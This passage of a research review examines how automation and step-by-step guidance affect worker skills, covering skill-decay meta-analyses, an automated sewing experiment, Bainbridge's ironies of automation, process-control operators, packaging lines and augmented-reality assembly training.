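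People also lost less skill when the test resembled the original training. An operator who goes back to her old machine on a quiet afternoon should do better than one who has to use an unfamiliar machine during a breakdown. A plant that tests its operators only on the training bench could overestimate how well they would cope with a breakdown.

The evidence is mixed on whether overlearning, or continuing to practise after reaching proficiency, helps people retain skills. A 1992 meta-analysis found that it moderately improved retention. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but 87% of the studies they analysed did not report enough to tell how much overlearning had taken place. Among the experiments that Gawron reviews, people who had practised a balancing task well past mastery did better after four weeks than people who had stopped at mastery. In a tracking experiment, however, people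 who had practised for eight hours did no better after two years than people who had practised for one hour.

Several of the reviews that Gawron cites find that people's skill level before a break is the best predictor of their level after it. One of them also finds that the loss depends mainly on the length of the break. If so, an expert and a novice might lose similar amounts over the same break, but the expert would still be better afterwards.

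Arthur and colleagues included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which have little to do with sewing or welding. Tatel therefore reran their analysis using only skills that involve bodily movement. Among studies published up to 1998, the average loss of accuracy within the first week was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 for all tasks in the original analysis. After six months or more, the losses were again large.

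Tatel then added newer research, for a total of 457 sources. According to the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lose about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy per month of disuse and 0.06 of speed. They lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Tatel's regression lines imply that after six weeks people have lost about 0.4 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.2 of speed.

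The results behind these averages vary widely. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 comparisons, people performed better after the break than before it. Most of these breaks lasted a week or less, so the second test may have served as further practice. Tatel also suspects that many studies understate decay, because they average over several attempts and people relearn quickly during the test. People can also trade speed for accuracy, so someone who works carefully after a break may look slower without being less skilled.

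Wang's 2010 meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only training relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, less than half the loss Arthur and colleagues had found. It found no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the skills went unused. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people retain.

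Researchers also disagree about which factory skills fade fastest. Many have held that skill at continuous tasks, such as steering, lasts longer than skill at tasks made up of separate steps, such as starting up a machine. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, probably because most of their continuous tasks were also mentally demanding. Wang agreed with the older view, while Tatel found no consistent difference and noted that real jobs often mix the two kinds of task. People do not always forget long procedures quickly. In a 1978 experiment that Gawron describes, paid trainees learned to run a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings, and 70 days later they showed no significant loss of skill.

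### Six weeks at an automated sewing machine

In *Evaluation of Manual Skill Degradation Due to Automation in Apparel Manufacturing*, Zahid Rashid and Matthias Rötting studied 67 factory recruits, all men aged 18 to 28 who had passed a dexterity test and had never worked as sewing operators. During four weeks of training, the recruits practised machine control on paper, sewed on small squares of fabric, and then learned to attach the back pocket to a pair of jeans. They joined the production line once they reached about 60% of a fully proficient operator's speed.

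Rashid and Rötting randomly divided sewing operators into three groups. The manual group kept attaching pockets with ordinary sewing machines. The automated group moved to machines that attached the pockets automatically, so the operators only had to load and unload them, as Sprovieri (2023) explains in *Does Automation Affect Manufacturing Skills?* The alternating group switched between the two kinds of machine. Seven operators resigned, which left 20 in each group. Six weeks later, all three groups sewed pockets on manual machines.

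| Measure | Manual group | Alternating group | Automated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per pocket | 2.43 → 1.86 | 2.45 → 2.36 | 2.42 → 2.71 |
| Right first time | 87.3% → 95.9% | 89.3% → 86.5% | 87.4% → 75.8% |
| Pieces per day | 153.6 → 188 | 152 → 150 | 153.3 → 125 |

The automated group became 12% slower, and the share of its pieces that needed rework rose from 12.6% to 24.2%. If that rate held all day, each operator's output fell from about 134 good pieces a day to 95. Because quality fell along with speed, it is unlikely that these men were simply working more carefully.

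Rashid and Rötting report an effect size of 2.62 for the 12% slowdown, more than ten times what Tatel's regression implies for speed after six weeks. Much of the difference is probably due to how similar the recruits' times were. At the end of training, the standard deviation was only 0.07 minutes, about four seconds, so even a modest slowdown amounts to several standard deviations. The percentages give a better idea of what the change would mean for a factory.

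The final gap between the manual and automated groups divides into forgone learning and lost skill as follows:

| Measure | Learning gained by the manual group | Skill lost by the automated group | Lost skill as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per pocket | 0.57 | 0.29 | 34% |
| Right first time, percentage points | 8.6 | 11.6 | 57% |
| Pieces per day | 34.4 | 28.3 | 45% |

The two parts for speed add up to 0.86 minutes, slightly more than the measured gap of 0.85, because the groups started 0.01 minutes apart. For quality, unlike speed, the larger part of the gap is skill that the operators had six weeks earlier and then lost. This fits the finding by Arthur and colleagues that accuracy fades more than speed. But quality also has a ceiling. The manual group reached 95.9%, which left it little room to improve further and so keeps the forgone learning small.

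The figures for daily output are less reliable. The first is an average over a week, but Rashid and Rötting estimated the second from two hours of work.

The operators also took timed dexterity tests with four boards. The automated group's average time rose from 30.6 to 32.0 seconds. Rashid and Rötting write that the increase came only from the needle and pin boards, and they connect it to the aligning and needlework that these operators no longer practised. If that is right, it supports disuse as the cause, since a general loss of motivation should have slowed the operators on all four boards.

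It is impossible to determine how much of the combined change in dexterity was lost skill and how much was forgone learning, because Rashid and Rötting report two different final results for the manual group. In their text, the group improves from 31.6 to 29.3 seconds, but in their tables its final time is 31.2 seconds. Lost skill makes up 38% of the combined change if the final time was 29.3 seconds and 78% if it was 31.2.

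### The group that alternated

The alternating group roughly kept the skill it had at the end of training. Its cycle time improved slightly, its daily output hardly changed, and its quality fell by 2.8 percentage points. Sprovieri's article reports no differences for this group, but the changes in cycle time and quality were statistically significant.

The men may have sewed faster at the expense of quality, or they may have learned during their manual spells and forgotten during the others. As a rough check of the second explanation, suppose they spent half of the six weeks on each kind of machine, and learned and forgot at the same rates as the other two groups. They would then gain about 0.28 minutes from practice and lose about 0.14 from disuse, for a net improvement of 0.14 minutes, compared with the actual 0.09. The same calculation for quality predicts a decline of 1.5 points, which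 is smaller than the actual decline. Practice half the time seems to have been enough to offset the loss of speed but not quite enough to protect quality.

The alternating operators ended up half a minute slower per pocket than the manual group. Their speed had improved only about a sixth as much, although they had probably spent around half as much time at manual machines. A manager who checks only that nobody has become worse may therefore conclude that rotation, or another kind of refresher, is working.

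### Novices, one seam and full automation

The operators had just learned to sew, so they stood to miss more learning than experienced workers would. Experienced workers might also lose less through disuse, since their movements would be more automatic, but we cannot tell from this experiment. Rashid and Rötting recommend repeating the study with skilled workers.

All of the participants were young men, and they learned a single operation at which even small misalignments matter. Operators sewing a simpler seam might have lost less skill. Six weeks is also short compared with the years a worker may spend at an automated machine. Over those years the 12% slowdown could level off or worsen faster, so a straight-line projection would be a mistake.

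The machine also took over nearly everything that makes the task difficult. According to Rashid and Rötting, aligning, positioning and sewing make up 70–80% of the manual work, and the automated group did none of it. An assembler who follows lights to the right parts bin still picks up the parts and fits them together, so she keeps practising the manual work even if she no longer has to remember the sequence. The experiment therefore provides evidence about automation but little about assistance systems.

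There are also mistakes in the article that make it harder to interpret:

- **Rotation.** Rashid and Rötting write in one place that the alternating group changed machines every week and in another that it changed every three days. A manager who wanted to copy the schedule would not know which to use.
- **Quality.** They describe the alternating group's decline from 89.3% to 86.5% as an increase.
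- **Ranking of the groups.** Their discussion credits the automated group with the highest manual performance after six weeks, which contradicts their own results.
- **Starting levels.** They state that the groups did not differ after training, but their tables show that the manual group started about a second slower than the automated group on the dexterity test, and that the alternating group started with slightly better quality. Both differences were statistically significant.

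These mistakes do not change the main result, because the text and the tables agree on the cycle times and on the automated group's decline in quality. However, they make the experiment a weak basis for precise estimates, and a repeat by another team would be valuable.

Rashid and Rötting also wanted to find out how much refresher training the operators would need to regain their earlier level, but they report no recovery times. They let the automated group work at manual machines for two hours before the test, so the operators had probably relearned some of the skill by then, and the initial loss may have been larger than the test measured. They did not follow the operators afterwards, so it is unknown whether getting back to 2.42 minutes would have taken a day or several weeks.

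## Operators who supervise automated plants

Automation runs refineries and chemical plants nearly all the time, but an operator in the control room has to take over when it fails or cannot handle a situation. Engineers call this work supervisory control. Lost skill matters more here than in automated sewing, where an operator may never have to sew a pocket by hand again, because the plant depends on the operator's unaided performance in an emergency.

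### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. In her account, designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.

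An operator who takes over from the automation must control the plant by hand. To raise the temperature in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner turns the heat up too far, then overcorrects, and the temperature swings around the target. The experienced operator knows how large an adjustment to make and when to make it, and Bainbridge held that this skill is especially likely to deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for a year may therefore control the column like a beginner. When the temperature swings, she also cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment.

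She also needs to understand the process, because no procedure covers every fault and she sometimes has to work out a new response. Bainbridge gave two reasons why supervising doesn't maintain this understanding. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. The first reason concerns skill decay and the second concerns forgone learning. In 1983, former manual operators supervised many automated plants. Bainbridge wrote that these plants were "riding on their skills" and doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Chemical Processing's *Build Operator Expertise Faster* similarly reports that plants have become more reliable, so new operators see fewer unusual events they could learn from before the experienced ones retire.

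Calling a more experienced colleague may not help an operator who has to take over, since the colleague has probably had no recent practice either. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than average, but lack of practice has left them with less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

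Bainbridge did not measure how much skill operators had lost, so the conclusion depends on the premises. There is good evidence that people lose skills they don't use, although the speed varies widely. The premise that a person must take over holds only for some plants. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically, which makes it less important for the operator to be in practice. The argument is strongest for processes that someone must keep stable during a fault. It is weaker where alarms are frequent, because operators regularly practice controlling the process and thinking about it in their normal work.

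### Poor awareness, excessive trust and lost skill

Suppose the automation on a distillation column fails at night and the operator lets the pressure rise for ten minutes before she responds correctly. She may have lost her skill, but the delay has two other common explanations.

Bainbridge noted that operators who were about to take over manual control would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, so even a highly skilled one might miss, for example, that the pressure in a column is already rising.

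Alternatively, she may have trusted the automation too much, which psychologists call automation bias. If a diagnostic aid showed a faulty pressure sensor as the cause, she might have accepted this without looking at the other readings, although she could have found the real fault herself.

An incident report will often fit all of these explanations, but tests in a simulator can distinguish them:

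| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor awareness of the plant's state | Pause the simulation, hide the screens and ask for the current readings and trends. Then repeat the takeover after giving her time to study the plant. | She cannot report the readings, but copes well once she has had time. |
| Excessive trust in the aid | Have the aid give a wrong diagnosis that the readings contradict. Then set a comparable fault with the aid off. | She accepts the wrong diagnosis, but solves the comparable fault. |
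| Lost skill | Turn the aid off openly, give her time to study the plant, and compare her score with her own earlier unaided score. | She does worse than she used to, even though she knows the plant's state and that she has no aid. |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better displays or a slower handover could fix poor awareness, and seeing the aid fail during training could reduce excessive trust, but none of these would restore a skill the operator has lost.

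### Which part of the task the automation takes over

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the work a system does. A common scheme divides that work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when a system does more within a stage or extends to a later one. For example, an alarm that names the fault is more automated than one that only signals trouble, and a system that also recommends a response is more automated still.

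Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how the degree of automation affects people once they have to work unaided again. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, a task with demands similar to control-room work. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, the student had to identify it, order the right repair, and keep the affected system stable by hand for the minute the repair took.

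The researchers randomly assigned 14 students to each of four groups. The first group had no aid. The second group's aid diagnosed the fault, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed its plan. Everyone first worked unaided for 40 minutes. For the next two hours, the first group continued unaided while the others used their aids. Everyone then worked unaided for another 40 minutes.

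While the aids worked properly, the students who had them diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% in the manual group. When the aided students returned to unaided work, they were about as accurate as at the start, and faster.

The results for manual control were less favourable. The researchers measured how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range during a fault. Students whose aids had left the actions to them did considerably better at the end than at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. Most of this difference seems to come from the improvement among students who had acted themselves, so it is probably better described as forgone learning than as a loss of skill, the description Manzey and colleagues use. They also call the evidence weak, and they tested the difference after pooling the two groups with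 less automated aids.

The students seem to have kept the skills they went on practising. The researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong, and they still practised diagnosis by checking, on average, more than 90% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. The students with the most automated aid got less practice at stabilising the oxygen level. Diagnosis would probably suffer too if people stopped checking. Even within two hours, the students looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. An operator whose aid has been right for a year might check far less, and an experiment this short cannot show how her skill would change.

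The same experiment shows that people can trust an aid too much without having lost any skill. Near the end of the aided period, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. In the manual group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Lost skill probably does not explain the difference, because the aided students diagnosed faults as well as before once the aid was gone. The number who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly with the degree of automation.

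Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They seem not to have taken in what they saw, since students who made the mistake spent less time on each reading than those who caught it. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. They concluded that some people check too little, some look without paying attention, and others notice the contradiction but dismiss it. Requiring operators to open the right screens would therefore address only part of the problem.

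Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more automation makes it harder to return to manual work. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris in which people took longer to make planning decisions after using a decision aid. The slowdown was greatest with a system similar to the most automated aid in the capsule experiment. But in a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on essentially the same capsule task, people coped better with a complete breakdown if their aid had acted by itself unless they vetoed it. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses. That aid always gave them a fixed period to object, so the extra checking may explain the result better than the degree of automation does.

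Müller and Oehm warn against automating decisions and the choice of actions, drawing partly on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. They write that such automation makes operators more likely to accept wrong suggestions uncritically and does not help them understand the situation. Their warning concerns trust and awareness, so it does not by itself show that operators lose skill.

Diagnostic aids may also help with the rare cases that worried Bainbridge. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built an aid that detected faults in a simulated nuclear power plant and inferred their causes and consequences. Operators who used it were better than a control group at diagnosing both malfunctions with multiple causes and malfunctions they had not practised in training. If an aid remains reliable in such cases, the plant depends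 less on the operator's own diagnostic skill. However, the experiment compared aided with unaided work, so it cannot show how well the aided operators would have managed after losing the aid.

### Two weeks with advanced process control

Advanced process control is software that continually adjusts the settings of a chemical unit. Ordinary controllers each hold one quantity, such as a temperature, at a value the operator chooses. The advanced software works above these controllers, using a mathematical model of the unit to predict how temperatures, flows and other quantities will change together. It then adjusts several settings at once to keep the unit within its limits and as close as possible to its most profitable state, and repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive.

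A debutaniser is a distillation column that removes butane and lighter gases from heavier petroleum liquids. If too much butane stays in the liquid at the bottom, the column needs more heat, but more heat can also drive heavier material out at the top. An operator balances the two by changing the heat and the flow of liquid back into the column. When software does this for her, she may have little to adjust for long periods.

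In the Chemical Processing podcast *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), the engineer Dave Strobhar describes an experiment on whether advanced process control weakens operators' skills, as many in the industry had suspected for years. The Center for Operator Performance, which Strobhar founded, commissioned the work from James Henry of Lamar University. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, describes the centre as a consortium of plant-operating companies and vendors.

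Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutaniser from a computerised control system, until they reached a performance level they could sustain. The students then spent different lengths of time with advanced control switched on. According to Strobhar, they lost about 10% of their skill after one week. After two weeks without having to intervene, their accuracy fell from 60% to about 30%. Students who spent three to six weeks with advanced control on lost no more than those who spent two.

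Strobhar says that the decline came almost immediately, but by his figures most of it came in the second week. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points in the first week and 24 in the second if the 10% drop in the first week is a share of the original score, or by 10 and 20 if it means percentage points.

The further decline in the second week points to a loss of skill. Poor awareness could explain part of the overall drop, since a student who takes over a column after two weeks without intervening may not know what state it is in, but awareness should be about as poor after one week as after two.

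The levelling off is harder to interpret, because Strobhar does not give a score for people with no training. If an untrained person would score 30%, the students had lost everything they learned in three weeks and their scores could not fall any further. If an untrained person would score close to zero, the students had kept about half of what they learned.

Whichever is right, the decline was far faster than in Tatel's meta-analysis of movement skills, where people took more than six months to lose half the accuracy they had gained in training. Henry's students had only just learned a mentally demanding task, which may explain some of the difference.

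There are several reasons not to apply the figures directly to a refinery:

- **The participants were new to the work.** Strobhar expects experienced operators to show the same pattern with different numbers, but this experiment, like the one with sewing recruits, did not test that.
- **Important details are missing from Strobhar's account.** He does not give the number of students, how much their results varied or how Henry scored accuracy. He also does not mention a group that kept running the column by hand throughout. Without one, a loss of interest over the weeks could look like a loss of skill.
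- **Real operators may get more practice.** Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites two surveys in which advanced controllers were running 77% and 86% of the time on average. Operators had to manage without them for the rest, although an average can combine plants that almost never switch the software off with plants that have abandoned it.

The experiment is useful evidence that supervising can erode a newly learned control skill within weeks, but it is too thinly documented to show how often plant operators need practice. In Chemical Processing's *Next Generation of Operators Need Different Training*, Strobhar says that many companies already switch the software off so that operators can take control again, which costs them hundreds of thousands of dollars in revenue.

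Advanced control may also deskill the job, at least on ordinary days. Strobhar compares the software to an experienced operator who is always on duty, and in Automation World's *Improving human effectiveness* he says it could lower the expertise a plant needs. A company might then hire less experienced people, who would run the unit well as long as the software worked. One operator told him that advanced control "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". The experiment did not test this, but it is plausible if good operators use the time they gain to study the process while weaker ones rely on the software.

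### Packaging lines

Operators on packaging lines usually have the opposite problem, because their machines stop often. Müller and Oehm compare these lines with chemical and other process plants, but they call their account of packaging operators somewhat speculative because it relies heavily on informal observations and conversations with experts.

In a continuous process plant, operators intervene about five or six times an hour on average. Many of these interventions are adjustments to a running process, and serious accidents are rare. On new dairy packaging machines, one study found an average of only 4.5 minutes between faults, which would mean around a hundred in an eight-hour shift. Most took less than two minutes to clear. But at a juice bottling plant whose machines were past their early problems, the average was 748 minutes, or less than one fault per shift. Operators there may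 get almost as little practice with faults as those in a control room.

Frequent stoppages give operators practice at restarting the line, which is different from practice at diagnosing faults. Müller and Oehm describe a yoghurt plant where trays kept falling off a conveyor belt. The operators stopped the machines, cleaned up and restarted, but seven minutes later trays fell again. This continued until an operator on the next shift, who had seen the problem before, wiped the belt with a wet sponge, and no more trays fell during his shift. A later analysis found that dust from the cardboard trays had made the belt slippery, so the trays did not turn far enough at a bend and tipped over in the next section.

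The others had understandable reasons for not looking for the cause. The product is cheap, the line can restart at once, and operators often work under time pressure. The symptom may also appear several machines after its cause, and many operators know only their own part of the line. Restarting the line seems to work every time, at least for a few minutes. Operators therefore get quick feedback on whether they have cleared the stoppage but little on whether they have understood it. Bainbridge's point that frequent alarms keep operators in practice applies only if they think about the process when they respond.

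A diagnostic aid would pose different risks in control rooms and packaging plants. In a control room, it might replace reasoning that operators used to do, and their skill could decay. Many packaging operators call a technician when a fault needs diagnosis, so they have less diagnostic skill to lose. They might even learn something new if the aid showed that dust was making the belt slippery. They would probably learn less if it only displayed an instruction to wipe the belt.

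There is some evidence that operators learn to prevent faults when they get more responsibility for them. Müller and Oehm cite a 1991 study by Jackson and Wall in which a company gave operators of computer-controlled machine tools a wider range of tasks. Downtime fell from 150 to 26 minutes per shift. The researchers analysed how often faults occurred and how long they lasted, and attributed the improvement to operators running the machines in ways that prevented faults. They did not test diagnostic skill separately, but operators probably could not have prevented so many faults without learning something about their causes.

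## Workers who learn a job through step-by-step guidance

A recruit who learns an assembly job from projected instructions may learn less than she would from a colleague or a paper manual. It is hard to predict whether she will, because the guidance removes some effort that helps people learn and some that only hinders them.

### Why guidance might help or hinder learning

Suppose the recruit assembles a pump from 20 parts. A projector lights up the bin that holds the next part, shows where the part goes, and flashes red if she reaches into the wrong bin. According to cognitive load theory, which John Sweller introduced in 1988, people can process only a limited amount of new information at once. *Manual assembly learning, disability, and instructions* (2023) applies the theory to assembly work. Effort unrelated to the task itself, such as searching through a wordy manual, uses up attention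 she could spend on learning. If the projector saves her that effort, she can concentrate on grouping the steps into larger units, such as a subassembly she remembers as one thing. She also makes fewer mistakes, so she is less likely to practise a wrong method until it becomes a habit.

But the projector also saves her the effort of remembering what comes next and working out why a part does not fit. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) uses a theory of the mind called ACT-R to explain why this may matter. In this theory, people first tackle an unfamiliar problem by reasoning from facts, rules and examples. Through repeated attempts and feedback, they form "production rules", which link a condition to an action, such as "if the housing is in place, fit the spring". A recruit who follows the lights may instead form the rule "if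 a bin lights up, take a part from it", which works only while the projector is on.

Both accounts predict that guided recruits will do better work on the first day, so comparing guided with unguided work cannot show which account is right. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when the guidance ends.

### The guidance hypothesis

Researchers have studied a similar question in motor learning (how people learn movements) for decades. In 1984 Salmoni and colleagues published the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that people who get feedback on how well a movement went after every attempt do better during practice than people who get it less often, but worse later, without it. Because of this predicted reversal, the field came to regard a delayed test as the proper measure of learning. A study of deskilling needs an unaided test for much the same reason.

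Schmidt and Shapiro, in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, report experiments that fit the prediction. They told learners their results after only some attempts, or summarized the results after a set of attempts. Compared with feedback after every attempt, both methods made people perform worse during training but better on a later test without feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that learners who always hear their results come to rely on them and do not learn important features of the task, possibly including how to notice their own errors.

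The evidence for the hypothesis is weak, even though it became a textbook principle. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or on later tests. A related analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, put the advantage of less feedback at 0.06 standard deviations on an immediate test and 0.21 on a delayed one. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance. McKay and colleagues also found that most studies had far too few participants, so the hypothesis is unproven but not refuted.

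Individual experiments conflict too. In *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, people who saw feedback while they moved did better in training than people who saw it only after each attempt, but worse once the researchers took it away. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people used sound feedback to learn an unfamiliar way of coordinating the joints of the arm. Those who heard the sounds on every attempt remembered the movement better than those who heard them on half of their attempts.

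Work instructions also differ from feedback because they come before an attempt. A learner who gets feedback during or after an attempt still has to decide what to try, while a learner who follows instructions does not. Instructions could therefore harm learning more than feedback does, but this is a guess. The guidance hypothesis is a good reason to test workers without their assistance system, but not enough to assume that they will fail.

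### Assembly tested without the guidance

*Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work* (Büttner, Prilla and Röcker, 2020) compared three ways of learning an assembly task. Augmented reality adds digital information to a person's view of the real world, through a headset or, as in this study, a projector above the workbench. Participants learned to build a 24-part pneumatic model from a construction kit, practising until they knew the 23 steps by heart. One group learned from the projections, another from a paper manual and a third from a personal trainer. A day later, everyone built the model unaided. Those who made mistakes then practised again, and everyone took another unaided test a week after the first session.

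| Average per person | Trainer (8 people) | Projection (9) | Paper manual (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors after one day | 0.88 | 4.44 | 5.57 |
| Extra practice rounds on the second day | 0.50 | 1.78 | 2.14 |
| Errors after one week | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.43 |

After a day, the people who had learned from the projections made about five times as many errors as those with a trainer, and did not differ significantly from those with a manual. After a week, the groups did not differ significantly. Büttner and colleagues conclude that the training method makes no difference to long-term memory once people have learned the task properly. However, they acknowledge that the extra practice may have evened out the groups, since it went to the people who remembered least.

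The comparison with paper is probably biased slightly against the projections. Two people in the paper group learned the task wrongly without realising it, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The projection system alerted users to errors, so nobody in that group could make the same kind of mistake for long.

The way the training ended may also have affected the results. Users could hide the videos and then the projected lights, until the system only alerted them to errors. To finish training, they had to build the model in this mode without triggering an alert, so they practised recalling the sequence before the test. Workers do not get this practice in a factory that leaves the projections on all day. The experiment therefore measured how much people learn from projections when they are trying to do without them, which may be more than they would learn by just following them.

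*Manual assembly learning, disability, and instructions* summarises a Dutch study by Bosch and colleagues that also gradually reduced the guidance. Novices with disabilities learned to assemble part of a solar panel with help from a person, and some also had projected instructions that shrank every ten minutes. The projection group was slower at first but faster by the end of training. When the researchers removed the projections, the two groups worked at about the same speed, so the guidance had not made these workers dependent on it, but they had lost their speed advantage.

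Two experiments from 2026 found larger benefits that outlasted the guidance. *WeldAR* (2026) compared augmented reality with video for teaching novices to weld. Each novice trained with both, some starting with augmented reality and others with video, and took an unassisted test after each. On the first test, those who had trained with augmented reality welded significantly better than those who had trained with video. On the test after video training, people who had started with augmented reality also did better than people who had started with video, but they had trained twice by then, so extra practice may explain that result.

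In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), two groups of people demonstrated how to handle an object, and the researchers trained robots on the demonstrations. Before any guidance, the groups' robots succeeded in 14% and 17% of attempts. One group then practised with augmented-reality guidance. When its members later gave new demonstrations without the guidance, their robots succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 15% for the control group. The skill also carried over to a different object, with success rates of 91% for the guided group and 25% for the control group.

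The guidance in these two experiments probably gave learners information they could not easily get for themselves. In *WeldAR*, the improvement came mainly from tool angle and travel speed, which a novice can hardly judge by eye. It is also hard to tell whether a demonstration will be useful to a robot. But a recruit learning the order of 20 parts can find it on a sheet of paper, so the projector gives her less new information and more that she would otherwise have to remember. This might explain why the welding results look so much better than the assembly results, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

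Other studies have found that augmented reality helps people remember what they learned for longer. In *The Effect of Interactive Manufacturing Work Instructions as a Training Tool*, Yun found that people needed about as much training to learn an assembly task from augmented reality as from paper or interactive 3D documents, but that augmented reality was better for long-term recall. *Does augmented reality help in industrial training* reports benefits, especially for memory after a month, although users took longer to get used to the augmented environment and read its text.

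### Experiments that left some instructions in place

Moghaddam, Wilson and colleagues (2021) sometimes draw more optimistic conclusions in *Exploring augmented reality for worker assistance versus training* than their study design supports. They had 20 engineering students assemble a fuel cell module for a marine engine in 13 steps. Ten students wore a headset that showed text, an expert's video and 3D animations, and ten used written instructions and drawings on paper. Each student built the module on three separate days, then a fourth time a few days later, when the two groups swapped instructions.

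| Round | Headset group: minutes | Headset group: errors | Paper group: minutes | Paper group: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 1.1 | 41.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 0.7 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| 4, instructions swapped | 14.9 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 0.4 |

(The article also gives 17.3 minutes for the headset group's third round, which does not affect the comparison much.)

The paper group became faster than the headset group but never more accurate. Moghaddam and colleagues suspect that the paper group stopped reading the instructions and worked from memory, while the headset group still had to click through the steps. If so, the paper group was practising recall, as critics of guidance would hope, but some of what it recalled was wrong. The headset group learned to build the module with few errors and continued to do so without the headset. But its fourth attempt still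 took three minutes longer than the paper group's third.

Moghaddam and colleagues conclude that people who trained with the headset remembered the task better. But the headset group still had the paper instructions in the final round and could look up a forgotten step, so the round tested whether they could work without the headset, rather than without any help. The share of students who reported high or very high dependence on the headset fell from 70% at first to 20% after the third round.

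Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025), in *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*, studied apprentices at an industrial training centre in Spain who had never repaired a chipped car windshield. The apprentices did the repair by following the same steps on either a headset or a smartphone, then repeated it four weeks later with the same device. The researchers analysed results from 23 apprentices. The average repair time fell from 49.4 to 34.9 minutes with the headset and from 47.9 to 40.1 minutes with the smartphone. An expert rated the headset group's repairs higher the first time, but the difference had disappeared by the second repair.

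Both groups evidently retained something over four weeks without access to the instructions. It is unclear how much of it was skill at repairing windshields, because they had also become used to the device, and a headset probably takes more getting used to than a phone. Nobody did the repair without instructions, a test that would have been easy to add and would have revealed much more about learning.

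*Manual assembly learning, disability, and instructions* reports an experiment at a sheltered workplace in the Netherlands, where 24 workers assembled part of a child's car seat for two hours. A third could not read, a third had a cognitive disability, and a third were sensitive to stress or relied heavily on a mentor. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to paper instructions, animations on a screen, projections, or adaptive projections, which hid text, pictures and other cues as the worker got faster.

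Workers with projections built the first piece in 886 seconds on average, compared with about 1,180 seconds for workers with paper or animations, although only the difference from animations was statistically significant. They also needed the mentor's help more often, about eight times during the first piece compared with four. Later, no differences in speed were significant. Workers with adaptive projections were the fastest on average once their times had levelled off, but their times varied more. The researchers suggest that some of these workers lacked confidence when information disappeared and had to ask the mentor because they could not call it back.

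In the article, "retention" in this last phase means staying near one's best speed within the same session, with the instructions still on. Only the adaptive system withdrew any help, gradually and in part. The result is a useful warning that help can be withdrawn too fast for some workers, but it cannot show what any of them would have remembered the next day.

### Guidance with an introduction to the whole process

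Wotschack, Vladova and colleagues (2023), in *Learning via assistance systems in industrial manufacturing*, investigated whether guided newcomers do better if someone first explains the whole process. They expected this because case studies of real plants suggest that process knowledge helps workers deal with mistakes and surprises, even in low-skilled jobs. In a simulated factory at the University of Potsdam, 59 students produced artificial knee joints by operating machines in a strict order. An assistance system showed them each step, and they could press a button for more help. 35 of the students first had a ten-minute introduction to how the tasks fit together, while the other 24 learned from the system alone.

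On average, the introduction made little difference. Students who had it completed 8.8 pieces in 90 minutes, compared with 8.3 for the others, but they deviated slightly more from the correct sequence. They also pressed the help button less often. The researchers then divided the students by how many pieces they had made:

| Pieces made in 90 minutes | Students with the introduction, compared with students without it |
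|---|---|
| 2–6 | Significantly fewer pieces; similar errors |
| 7–9 | Slightly more pieces; more errors |
| 10–15 | More pieces; fewer errors until the last phase |

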